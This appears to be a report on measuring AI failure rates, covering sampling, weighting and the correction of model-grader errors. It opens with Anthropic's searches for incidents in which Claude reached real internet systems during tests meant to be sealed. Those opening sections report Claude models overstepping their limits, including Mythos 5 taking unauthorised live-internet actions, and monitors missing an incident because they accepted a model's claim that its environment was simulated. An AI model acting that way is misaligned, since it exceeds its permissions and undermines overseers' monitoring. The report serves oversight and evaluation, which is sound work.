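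In its August post on security, Anthropic admitted to another gap. It had built up its monitoring of agents inside the company but had missed evaluations, especially those involving third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it only had software review a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

According to a letter to Anthropic from Casar (2026), a US congressman, the company began to search those transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It was looking for cases in which Claude had reached real systems on the internet during a cybersecurity test that should have been sealed off. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents.

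Anthropic's method for choosing the 141,000 was the weak point. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an "agentic search", meaning a search run by an AI agent. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them. That incident dated from January, but the company had told Casar in August that the earliest was in April.

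In a letter dated 2 September, Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation the search had covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later. The first question was more useful, because its answer would have let outsiders look for what was missing. Readers can also misunderstand a number when the frame is not clearly described. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) took the 141,006 runs to be ones in which the AI had open internet access, while Anthropic describes them as runs in which it believed access was possible.

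After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subagents, which are agents that other agents start. Having Claude read all of them closely would have been very expensive, so the company scanned them in two stages:

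1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1 in 52.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for actual incidents.

The scan found the four known incidents again and no others at least as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, because it no longer depends on someone's guess about which tests could reach the internet. But the scan could still have missed an incident if its transcript was not among the 481 million, if the transcript contained no sign that the first stage recognised, or if Claude misread it. If the first stage passed 95% of incidents to Claude and Claude recognised 90% of those, the scan would find about 86% of incidents.

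Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence of what percentage of all incidents the scan catches. A scan that caught only half of them would still catch all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it ran the scan. The second stage may also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the four incidents, they missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The reviewer in the large scan did catch that incident, but a different transcript might have fooled it.

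A random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside would partly check that stage, much like the test that Sharma and colleagues ran on their screening model, but it would probably contain no incidents this rare. An independent record would be more useful. For example, network logs could show which test environments had contacted the internet, whatever the transcripts contained. Casar asked whether anyone had collected such logs and who was responsible for reviewing them.

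Even the wider search doesn't account for every serious incident involving Claude. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. Anthropic left this case out of its assessment of the four and planned to examine it separately. The case may not have met the definition of an incident, because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, or its transcripts may not have been among the 481 million. The scan's finding of no further incidents therefore applies only to the transcripts it covered and the definition it used.

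The number of transcripts in the wider search would also be a poor denominator for an incident rate. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of the transcripts in the first search. All four incidents involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts in the second. The apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, mostly because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts from settings where such an incident was unlikely or impossible. To estimate how often Claude attacks real systems when a test accidentally leaves the internet open, the company would need to count the runs that had this accidental access.

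## Drawing a sample and estimating a rate

The developer in the example has 80 million conversations a month in its sampling frame, far too many to read carefully. A much smaller random sample can give a good estimate of the failure rate. The calculations below assume that the grader labels every conversation correctly, although all real graders make some mistakes.

### A simple random sample

In a simple random sample, every conversation in the frame has the same chance of selection. For the app, the developer would:

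1. List the month's 50 million conversations and remove duplicates, because a conversation that appears twice has twice the chance.
2. Pick 50,000 at random, or pick a random starting point and take every 1,000th conversation.
3. Label each one and count the failures.
4. Divide the count by 50,000.

If the list is in order of time, taking every 1,000th conversation also spreads the sample evenly over the month.

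With a true rate of 2 per 10,000, the sample should contain about 10 failures, but the count will vary by chance. About one sample in four would contain either six or fewer failures or fourteen or more, so two careful assessors could report rates of 1.2 and 2.8 per 10,000 in the same month without either making a mistake.

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for this kind of luck. If the developer drew many samples and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often misread this as a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside one particular interval. The interval also allows only for luck in drawing the sample, not for gaps in the frame.

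The usual calculation starts from the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth over many samples. For a failure rate p and a sample of n conversations, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

The standard error here is √(0.0002 × 0.9998 / 50,000), or about 0.63 per 10,000. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.8 to 3.2 per 10,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many conversations.

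This interval assumes that estimates scatter symmetrically around the truth, which is a poor approximation when there are few failures. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They consider the method adequate for thousands of questions, but when failures are rare, even a sample that large can contain too few of them. With three failures in 50,000 conversations, for example, the lower end of the interval would fall below zero.

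Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 10 failures in 50,000, the interval is 1.1 to 3.7 per 10,000. It extends further above the estimate than below, as expected for a rate this close to zero. In the app, that range corresponds to about 5,400 to 18,400 failures a month.

### Guaranteeing enough of each context

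Stratified sampling means dividing the frame into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. To get the overall rate, the developer multiplies each group's rate by that group's share of use and adds the results.

One reason to do this is to learn about small groups. Suppose 2% of the app's conversations are in Portuguese. A simple random sample of 50,000 would include about 1,000 of them, and at the app's average failure rate those would probably contain no failures. The developer can sample more Portuguese conversations, but if the total sample size is fixed, it must sample fewer in other languages. Yansaneh's *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys* describes a compromise by the statistician Leslie Kish, which sizes each group's sample in proportion to √(W² + 1/H²), where W is the group's share of the population and H is the number of groups.

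| How the developer divides 50,000 | Portuguese conversations | Failures expected among them | Standard error for the whole app, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Kish's compromise | 15,600 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Equally | 25,000 | 5 | 0.88 |

Even the equal split would give only a rough estimate of the Portuguese rate. A developer that wants a separate figure for each of twenty languages needs a much larger sample, or has to accept rough figures for most of them.

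### Sampling risky conversations more often

Evaluators can also use strata to focus effort where failures are most common. Suppose a classifier that takes little compute gives every app conversation a risk score, and the 1% with the highest scores contain 80% of the failures. The risky group then has 500,000 conversations with 8,000 failures, a rate of 1.6%. The other 49.5 million have 2,000 failures, or about 0.4 per 10,000.

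If the developer reads 25,000 conversations from each group, it should find about 400 failures in the risky group and one in the rest. Dividing 401 by 50,000 would give 80 per 10,000, forty times the true rate. To correct this, the developer has to weight each sampled conversation by the number of conversations it represents, which is how Strief and Meeden recommend thinking of weights in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*. Each risky conversation in the sample represents 20 in the app (500,000 / 25,000), and each of the others represents 1,980. The estimate is 400 × 20 + 1 × 1,980 = 9,980 failures, or 2.0 per 10,000.

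The same idea works when every conversation has its own probability of selection. Let π be that probability, and let y be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of failures is the sum, over the sampled conversations, of

y / π.

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is unbiased, which means its average over all the samples the developer might have drawn equals the true number. Each failure enters the sample with probability π and adds 1/π to the total when it does, so its average contribution is π × 1/π = 1, whatever π is. A failure in the risky group is 99 times as likely to enter the sample as one outside it, so it counts for one ninety-ninth as much.

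Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* checks this with an example small enough to list every possible sample. Three farms produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, or 42 in total. The sampler makes two draws, choosing the farms with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 each time, and may draw the same farm twice. The sampler divides each drawn farm's wheat by that farm's probability and averages the two results. The nine possible pairs of draws give estimates from 30 to 50, and their average, weighted by each pair's probability, is exactly 42. If the sampler ignored the probabilities and multiplied the mean of the two draws by three, the estimates would average 51, because the biggest farm is drawn more often than the others.

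An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Penn State's version above, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, uses the probability of selecting a farm on each draw. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator uses the probability that a farm appears in the sample at all. Both average 42 in this example, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimator has about four times the variance (the square of the standard error).

The guarantee also fails if some conversations have no chance of selection. A developer that read only the risky group would never see the 2,000 failures outside it, and its estimate would settle at 1.6 per 10,000. Whoever draws the sample also has to record the selection probabilities at the time. Conversations that staff picked because users complained have no known probability of selection, so nobody can weight them correctly afterwards.

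A team that can't or doesn't want to weight a deliberately enriched sample can keep it separate from the proportional sample. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real conversations, did this to study messages that can't be understood without remembering earlier ones. Its proportional sample contained only 40 such messages, so the paper added 364 more that its selection process had picked for needing memory. It calculated every rate for ordinary traffic from the proportional sample alone and used the extra messages only for comparisons among memory-dependent messages.

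### Why the missed failures dominate the error

The equal split lowers the standard error from 0.63 to about 0.41 per 10,000. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the 2,000 failures that the risk score missed. For a stratified sample, the variance is the sum over the groups of

W² × p × (1 − p) / n,

where W is a group's share of use, p its failure rate and n the number of its conversations in the sample. The low-risk group accounts for 96% of that sum.

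This is because a failure in the low-risk group carries far more weight than one in the risky group. If the developer found 380 failures in the risky group instead of 400, its estimate would fall by only 0.08 per 10,000. One more or one fewer failure in the low-risk group would change the estimate by 0.4. The sample should contain one such failure on average, but 36% of samples would contain none and 27% would contain at least two. With 400 failures in the risky group, the developer would report 1.6 per 10,000 if it found none in the low-risk group and 2.4 if it found two. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* explains that the variance becomes large when some units have a far smaller chance of selection than others.

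So the developer should read more low-risk conversations than an equal split allows. The best division is Neyman allocation (Zuev, 2013, *Math 408, Lecture 19*), which gives each group a share of the sample proportional to W × √(p × (1 − p)). That product is about 0.00125 for the risky group and 0.0063 for the rest, so the risky group should get about 17% of the sample.

| How the developer divides 50,000 | From the risky 1% | Failures expected in the sample | Standard error per 10,000 |
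|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 500 | 10 | 0.63 |
| In proportion to size | 500 | 10 | 0.63 |
| Equally | 25,000 | 401 | 0.41 |
| Best split | 8,300 | 135 | 0.34 |

A simple random sample would need about 175,000 conversations to match the best split. If a better score put 95% of failures in the risky 1% instead of 80%, the best split's standard error would fall to about 0.20. With the current score, it would fall only to 0.28 even if the developer could read the whole risky group and 50,000 other conversations.

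Neyman's formula requires the failure rates that the developer is trying to measure, but last month's rates would probably be good enough because the split doesn't need to be exact. In the example, giving the risky group anything from 10% to 30% of the sample keeps the standard error at about 0.35 or below. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider the formula generally infeasible for monitoring because the failure rates are unknown. They instead divide the sample between groups in proportion to size, and then favour high-scoring items within each group.

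A bad score is a more serious problem. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro compared sampling methods on six classification datasets. On one, a set of breast cancer cases, sampling by score alone was 0.92 times as efficient as simple random sampling, while combining the score with strata was 1.65 times as efficient. The combination usually did best, but on a set of handwritten digits the score alone did better.

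The table also shows that the equal split finds three times as many failures as the best split but estimates their rate less precisely. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar tension in 17 models that classify computer code. Picking the cases a model was least certain about exposed failures early, but using features of its internal representations was more reliable for estimating its accuracy. The results varied a lot by task and model, and some statistical sampling methods improved the estimates without consistently finding fewer failures. A developer that wants many failures to study might reasonably choose the equal split, as long as it weights the results before reporting a rate.

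### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest, an image and video sharing platform, has used risk-weighted sampling every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Although the system measures content on a platform rather than conversations with a model, the paper gives an unusually full account of a working prevalence measurement, including the formulas and the ways they can fail.

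The system estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy that day. If item j had C_j views, and Y_j is 1 when it breaks the policy and 0 when it doesn't, this exposure-weighted prevalence is

θ = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j.

A bad image that nobody saw adds nothing, and one with a million views adds a million to the numerator. To choose which items to label, the system gives each a weight

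w_j = C_j^ν × (s_j^γ + ε),

where s_j is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect selection, and ε is a small positive number that gives even the safest-looking items some chance. Pinterest normally sets both exponents to 1. An item with 10,000 views and a score of 0.02 then has a weight of about 200, and an item with 100 views and a score of 0.9 has a weight of about 90. The probability of selection on each draw, p_j, is the item's weight divided by the sum of all weights.

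After labelling, the system estimates prevalence by adding up over the sampled items:

estimated θ = Σ (C_j Y_j / p_j) / Σ (C_j / p_j).

This is a ratio estimator, because both the violating views and the total views come from the sample. With Pinterest's settings, the views cancel and each item counts roughly in proportion to 1/s_j. A violation with a score of 0.02 therefore moves the estimate about 45 times as much as one with a score of 0.9. As in the developer's example, a few violations with large weights can sway the estimate. Dobi and colleagues report that this can happen on some days, and that the system flags those days for a closer look.

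The score affects only which items enter the sample, not how the system labels them, so a worse score should make the estimate less precise but not biased. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, a severely degraded score widened the confidence interval by 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value. In production, weighting by risk as well as views made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as large, depending on the policy.

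Raising γ narrows the interval only up to a point. In the same simulated population, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few very large weights determined each estimate. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

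To watch for this, Pinterest reports a figure for the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would give the same precision. It uses an approximation by Kish,

(Σ a)² / Σ a²,

where a is C_j / p_j for each sampled item. If all the weights are equal, this gives the actual sample size, and the more uneven they are, the smaller it gets. At γ = 4 it fell to about 1% of the number of labels.

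Kish's figure is useful for spotting extreme weights, but it is a poor measure of precision when the sampling favours likely failures. For the developer's equal split it gives about 25,500, though the estimate is as precise as one from a simple random sample of 121,000. The formula accounts for how uneven the weights are but not for the benefit of sampling where the failures are. The figure can also stay nearly the same when precision falls. In Pinterest's simulation it hardly changed as the score got worse, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violations in the sample.

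A single daily sample can also be broken down in many ways without new labelling, because the system stores each sampled item's view counts by country, by source (such as search or the home feed), and so on. To estimate the prevalence in Brazil, an analyst replaces C_j in the estimator with the item's Brazilian views and keeps the original selection probabilities. But a small country may have only a few violations in the sample, which makes its confidence interval wide.

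### What carries over to model conversations

Most of the method transfers directly. A developer can score every conversation, give each a known and positive chance of selection, label the sampled conversations, and divide each label by its conversation's chance of selection. If the developer stores the product, language, model version and customer with each sampled conversation, it can calculate a rate for any of them later. The ratio estimator is especially helpful when labels are also needed to work out the denominator. To estimate how often the assistant gets dose questions wrong, the developer would divide the weighted number of unsafe answers by the weighted number of dose questions in the same sample.

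One Pinterest item may have a million views, so one label can account for a million experiences. A conversation with an AI system usually has one reader, so the exposure term C_j is 1 and does not affect the weight. Views would still matter for model output that many people see, such as an automatic summary at the top of a popular search page.

A developer's records are less complete than those of Pinterest, which logs every view on its own platform, so the developer's estimate covers only part of the model's use.

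### Conversations from the same customer

For the second channel, the developer may need to study customers individually, because a grader can't judge a conversation without knowing what the product is for. Suppose it picks 200 customers and reads 500 conversations from each, or 100,000 in total. These contain much less information than 100,000 conversations picked independently, because those from one customer share instructions, tools and similar users. If a tax adviser's assistant gives no unsafe doses in its first 50 conversations, the next 450 will add very little.

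The within-customer correlation, ρ, measures how alike these conversations are. It is 0 if two conversations from the same customer are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all of a customer's conversations have the same result. With b conversations from each customer, Yansaneh gives the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, called the design effect, as approximately

1 + (b − 1) × ρ.

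With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95, so the effective sample size is 100,000 / 25.95, or about 3,850. A developer that ignored the clustering would report a rate of 5 per 10,000 with a standard error of 0.7, but the correct standard error is 3.6. With the correct standard error, the developer couldn't be confident that this channel was any worse than the app.

For a failure this rare, even a correlation of 0.05 implies that customers' failure rates have a standard deviation of about 50 per 10,000, ten times the average. In practice, a few customers would account for most of the failures, so the estimate would depend on whether the sample happened to include them.

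Similar effects appear in model tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions clustered around 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this clustering in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On two other tests it rose by factors of 1.1 and 1.9. These figures, together with the average number of questions per cluster, imply correlations within clusters of very roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, found an average correlation of 0.06 across selected indicators from 48 household surveys. A developer has to estimate its own correlation, and can do so from an earlier sample by dividing (design effect − 1) by (b − 1). *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors for model tests.

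The remedy is to sample more customers before more conversations:

| Customers | Conversations from each | Total | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 3,850 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 3,930 |
| 400 | 25 | 10,000 | 4,550 |
| 400 | 250 | 100,000 | 7,430 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 100,000 | 29,000 |

With 200 customers, the effective sample size cannot exceed about 200 / 0.05 = 4,000, however many conversations the developer reads. With 400 customers, the developer can exceed 4,000 by reading a tenth as many conversations as originally.

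Adding a customer takes extra work, since someone must learn how the product works and perhaps ask permission. If that takes as much work as k extra conversations, the best number of conversations to sample from each customer is about √(k × (1 − ρ) / ρ). For k = 25 and ρ = 0.05, that is 22. The work required for 500 conversations from each of 200 customers would then cover 22 from each of about 2,200, raising the effective sample size from 3,850 to around 24,000.

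If the developer chose customers with equal probability and read the same number of conversations from each, a small customer's conversations would be far more likely to be selected than a large one's, and the developer would need to weight them. Yansaneh describes a way to avoid this weighting, which is to choose customers with probability proportional to their size and then read the same number of conversations from each. For example, a customer with 30,000 of the channel's 30 million conversations has a 200 × 30,000 / 30,000,000, or 20%, chance of being among the 200 chosen. If it is chosen, the developer reads 500 of its conversations, so each has a 500 in 30,000 chance of being read. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in 300. The customer's size cancels out, so every conversation has the same chance. A customer with more than 150,000 conversations would need a probability above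 100%, so the developer should include every such customer and treat each as its own stratum.

The clustering penalty arises because the sample leaves some customers out. If the channel had only 200 customers and the developer sampled conversations at random from every one, each customer would be a stratum and the penalty would not apply to that month's rate. It would apply if the developer used the same data to predict the failure rate among customers it had not yet signed up.

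## Labelling the sample and correcting for grader errors

To estimate a failure rate from a sample, a person or a model must first label each conversation as a failure or not. At two minutes each, 50,000 conversations would take one person about ten months of full-time work. With human reviewers, Pinterest could measure prevalence only every month or quarter. Dobi and colleagues report that switching to a model cut the cost of a label by about 95% and made daily measurement possible. OpenAI also uses models to label conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

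When failures are rare, though, a grader's mistakes can distort the rate far more than bad luck in drawing the sample.

### Writing a grader and testing it

A model grader is usually a general-purpose model with written instructions. The developer writes these instructions by adding rulings on awkward cases to its definition of the failure. For unsafe doses, one ruling might cover conversations that don't give the user's age. At Pinterest, policy experts review the instructions, and the grader returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level.

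The instructions must also let the grader answer that nothing is wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a tool called Anthropic Insights, in which Claude answers fixed questions about a sample of conversations. According to the appendix, if a question asks for the problem in each conversation, Claude will find one every time, and may label a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence".

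When the grader scores severity, the measured rate also depends on the cut-off. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that see what their user sees, used GPT-4.1 to judge whether responses showed an understanding of a danger. Three people, by majority vote, judged that 66.2% of responses did, while GPT-4.1's scores gave 62.7% with one cut-off and 56.9% with the next.

Before launch, experts label a set of examples, often called a gold set, and the developer compares the grader's labels with theirs. The two most important figures are sensitivity, the share of real failures that the grader labels as failures, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless interactions it wrongly labels as failures. Pinterest launches a measurement only if the grader's results are close enough to a majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people also label a random part of each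 day's sample, which can reveal grader errors that didn't appear on the gold set.

Dobi and colleagues tested several graders on expert labels for two policies. The table shows how each differed, in percentage points, from one trained reviewer who was not a policy expert.

| Grader | Sensitivity, policy A | False positive rate, policy A | Sensitivity, policy B | False positive rate, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
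| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms than the human reviewer under policy A and more under policy B, so a developer can't assume that a grader that does well on one policy will do well on another. The table also shows that false positive rates on these gold sets were not tiny. Under policy A, the grader's rate was 2.7 points lower than the reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless items.

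### How well graders agree with people

Four recent papers compared a model grader's safety labels with people's. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared labels for reasoning traces and final answers, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared labels for replies from models acting as counsellors. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) and *SARSteer* (2025) compared labels for responses to prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

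| Paper | Agreement between grader and people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Chain of Risk* | 85–87%, on a five-point scale | 0.71–0.74, for safe or unsafe |
| *MHSafeEval* | 78–87% | 0.33–0.39 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 87% | about 0.69, calculated from its counts |
| *SARSteer* | 91% | 0.81 |

In *Chain of Risk*, the graders agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, so some of the disagreement probably comes from cases with no clear answer. But percentage agreement can be very misleading when failures are rare. With 2 failures per 10,000 conversations, a grader that never flagged anything would agree with the experts 99.98% of the time.

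Graders also differed in the direction of their errors. The grader in *SARSteer* wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe responses, or 14%, and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. The grader in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* missed 26 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. That paper reports a false positive rate of 3.7%, which is the 10 errors divided by all 270 responses. Only about 76 of those responses were safe, so the rate is about 13%. Anyone who wants to correct for a grader's errors should therefore ask how many safe and how many unsafe responses it labelled correctly and incorrectly, not just for the percentages.

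Small models can be much worse graders. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, to label about 280,000 responses. All three agreed on only about 22% of them.

Most ordinary conversations look nothing like a failure, so they should produce far fewer false alarms than these test sets. A test on a few hundred difficult responses can't show how many fewer.

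### From the measured rate to the true one

Let θ be the true prevalence, r the grader's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The grader correctly flags a share rθ of all conversations and wrongly flags a share f(1 − θ), so the measured rate is

m = rθ + f(1 − θ).

In the developer's app, θ is 2 per 10,000. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is far better than any result in the test sets above. In every 10,000 conversations it would flag:

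- 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 real failures
- 0.001 × 9,998 ≈ 10.0 harmless conversations

The measured rate is 11.8 per 10,000, nearly six times the true one, and only about 15% of the flagged conversations contain the failure. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would raise the measured rate to 12.0, slightly further from the true one. With this grader, the measured rate is too high for any failure that occurs in less than about 1% of conversations, and too low for more common ones.

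False alarms also make channels look more alike than they are. The channel with retained records has a true rate of 5 per 10,000, two and a half times the app's, but its measured rate of 14.5 is only 23% higher than the app's.

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f).

Here the correction gives (0.00118 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 2.0 per 10,000, which is the true rate. But the correction is accurate only if the developer knows f very precisely. Suppose the developer believes f is 0.10% when it is really 0.11%. The measured rate would be 12.8 per 10,000 and the corrected rate 3.1. If f were really 0.09%, the corrected rate would be 0.9. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If sensitivity were really 80% instead of the assumed 90%, the corrected rate would only fall to 1.8.

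Experts would have to label about 380,000 harmless conversations to estimate f to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, and a developer that could get that many labelled by experts would have little need for a model grader.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance for the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty:

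[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/n₁] / (r − f)².

Here n is the number of conversations the grader labelled. Experts checked the grader on n₀ harmless conversations and n₁ real failures. With n = 50,000, n₀ = 10,000 and n₁ = 100, the standard error is 3.9 per 10,000, almost twice the failure rate. Having the grader label a million conversations would reduce it only to 3.5. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, then spending the remaining expert labels on whichever error rate adds more uncertainty. For rare failures, that is the false positive rate.

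The correction works better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2% (95% Wilson interval 1.1% to 9.0%). The paper set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was below 3.2%, a rule that would report zero unsafe doses every month.

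If a grader misses most failures, correcting for its errors can still leave the true failure rate very uncertain. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for agents that carry out transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the defects. If such a grader flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the grader's exact error rates. In part of the paper's data, the grader flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a rate from that.

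### Having experts read the flags

For a rare failure, having experts check the flagged conversations is usually better than estimating the grader's false positive rate. In a simple random sample of 50,000 app conversations, the grader would flag about 59, so the experts would read only those. They would find about 9 real failures, and dividing by the grader's sensitivity gives 9 / 0.9 = 10 failures, or 2.0 per 10,000. The standard error is about 0.7 per 10,000, only slightly larger than the 0.63 for a perfect grader.

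This method has two weaknesses. The experts never see the failures that the grader missed, so the method has to estimate the grader's sensitivity from known failures, which may be easier to spot than the rest. It also depends on the experts being accurate. If they wrongly confirmed one in ten of the 50 false alarms, the estimate would rise to 3.1.

In a risk-weighted sample, the first flags to check are those on conversations that looked safe. With the equal split from the previous section, the 25,000 low-risk conversations would produce about 25 false alarms, each representing 1,980 conversations. These would add nearly 50,000 false failures a month to the estimate for a group with 2,000 real ones.

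A detector's flags can be wrong more often in real use than in a test. *ADR* (2026) describes Uber's system for detecting attacks and dangerous behaviour involving AI agents on employees' computers. The system raised no false alarms in a benchmark's 260 harmless tasks, but when analysts reviewed its alerts in real use, 49% were false, often because a complex but harmless session looked suspicious. The benchmark result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector with a 1% false positive rate would have about a 7% chance of raising no false alarms on that many tasks.

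### Combining many model labels with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the grader's labels on a large sample and corrects them with a small random sample that experts have also labelled. It doesn't need separate figures for sensitivity and false positives. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the basic estimate as

grader's rate in the large sample − (grader's rate − experts' rate) in the small sample.

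If the grader flags 11.8 per 10,000 in the large sample and overcounts by 9.8 in the small one, the estimate is 2.0. But the overcount is hard to measure when flags are rare. In this example, even with unlimited model labels, the standard error would be 2.3 times as large as it would be using the expert labels alone.

A refined version, PPI++, chooses how much to rely on the grader:

experts' rate + λ × (grader's rate in the large sample − grader's rate in the small sample).

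Setting λ to 0 leaves out the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the basic version. The best value here is about 0.15, close to the share of the grader's flags that are correct. This value makes the variance 14% lower than with expert labels alone, which is a small improvement for running the grader on millions of conversations.

The method is far more useful for common failures. Suppose the developer also measures needless flattery, which occurs in 5% of conversations, with a grader that has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. PPI++ would reduce the variance of the estimate by about 73%, so 1,000 expert labels would give about the same precision as 3,700 without it.

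Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples even the basic version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues object that the basic version can be biased when the expert-labelled conversations come from a different mix of uses than the rest. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids that bias if the grader's error rates are the same in both groups, but they often differ.

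### Why error rates differ between contexts

The 0.1% false positive rate in the app is an average. The app has 500,000 dose questions a month among its 50 million conversations, and a grader looking for unsafe doses will probably raise most of its false alarms there. If it raised all of them there, its false positive rate would be about 10% on dose questions and zero elsewhere. In a pharmacy's assistant where half of all conversations concern doses, the rate would then be about 5%. A developer that corrected with the app's 0.1% would report more than 500 failures per 10,000 conversations even if there were none.

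A model grader's reliability depends on the subject and language of the text it labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six model graders in six languages. The graders were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe because it treated any such advice from a model as unsafe, while the other graders mostly labelled it safe. Command-A's safety labels matched across translations of the same advice 98.7% of the time, but its agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. It had labelled nearly everything safe, so the high match rate is little evidence that it could recognise unsafe advice in any of the languages.

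Making a response more formal or more conversational, without changing its meaning, also changed some verdicts. Professional jargon is likely to have a similar effect. A grader without information about the product's purpose may flag a dose that is normal in intensive care because it would be dangerous at home.

Some apparent misuse is testing. When Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of nearly a million tool calls from its public API, one of the riskiest groups involved hidden code for stealing access keys. Anthropic believes many of these cases were security evaluations. At Uber, 17% of the reviewed alerts were real but not malicious, and most of those came from the company's own security testers. A grader can therefore label the action correctly but misjudge whether anyone was in danger.

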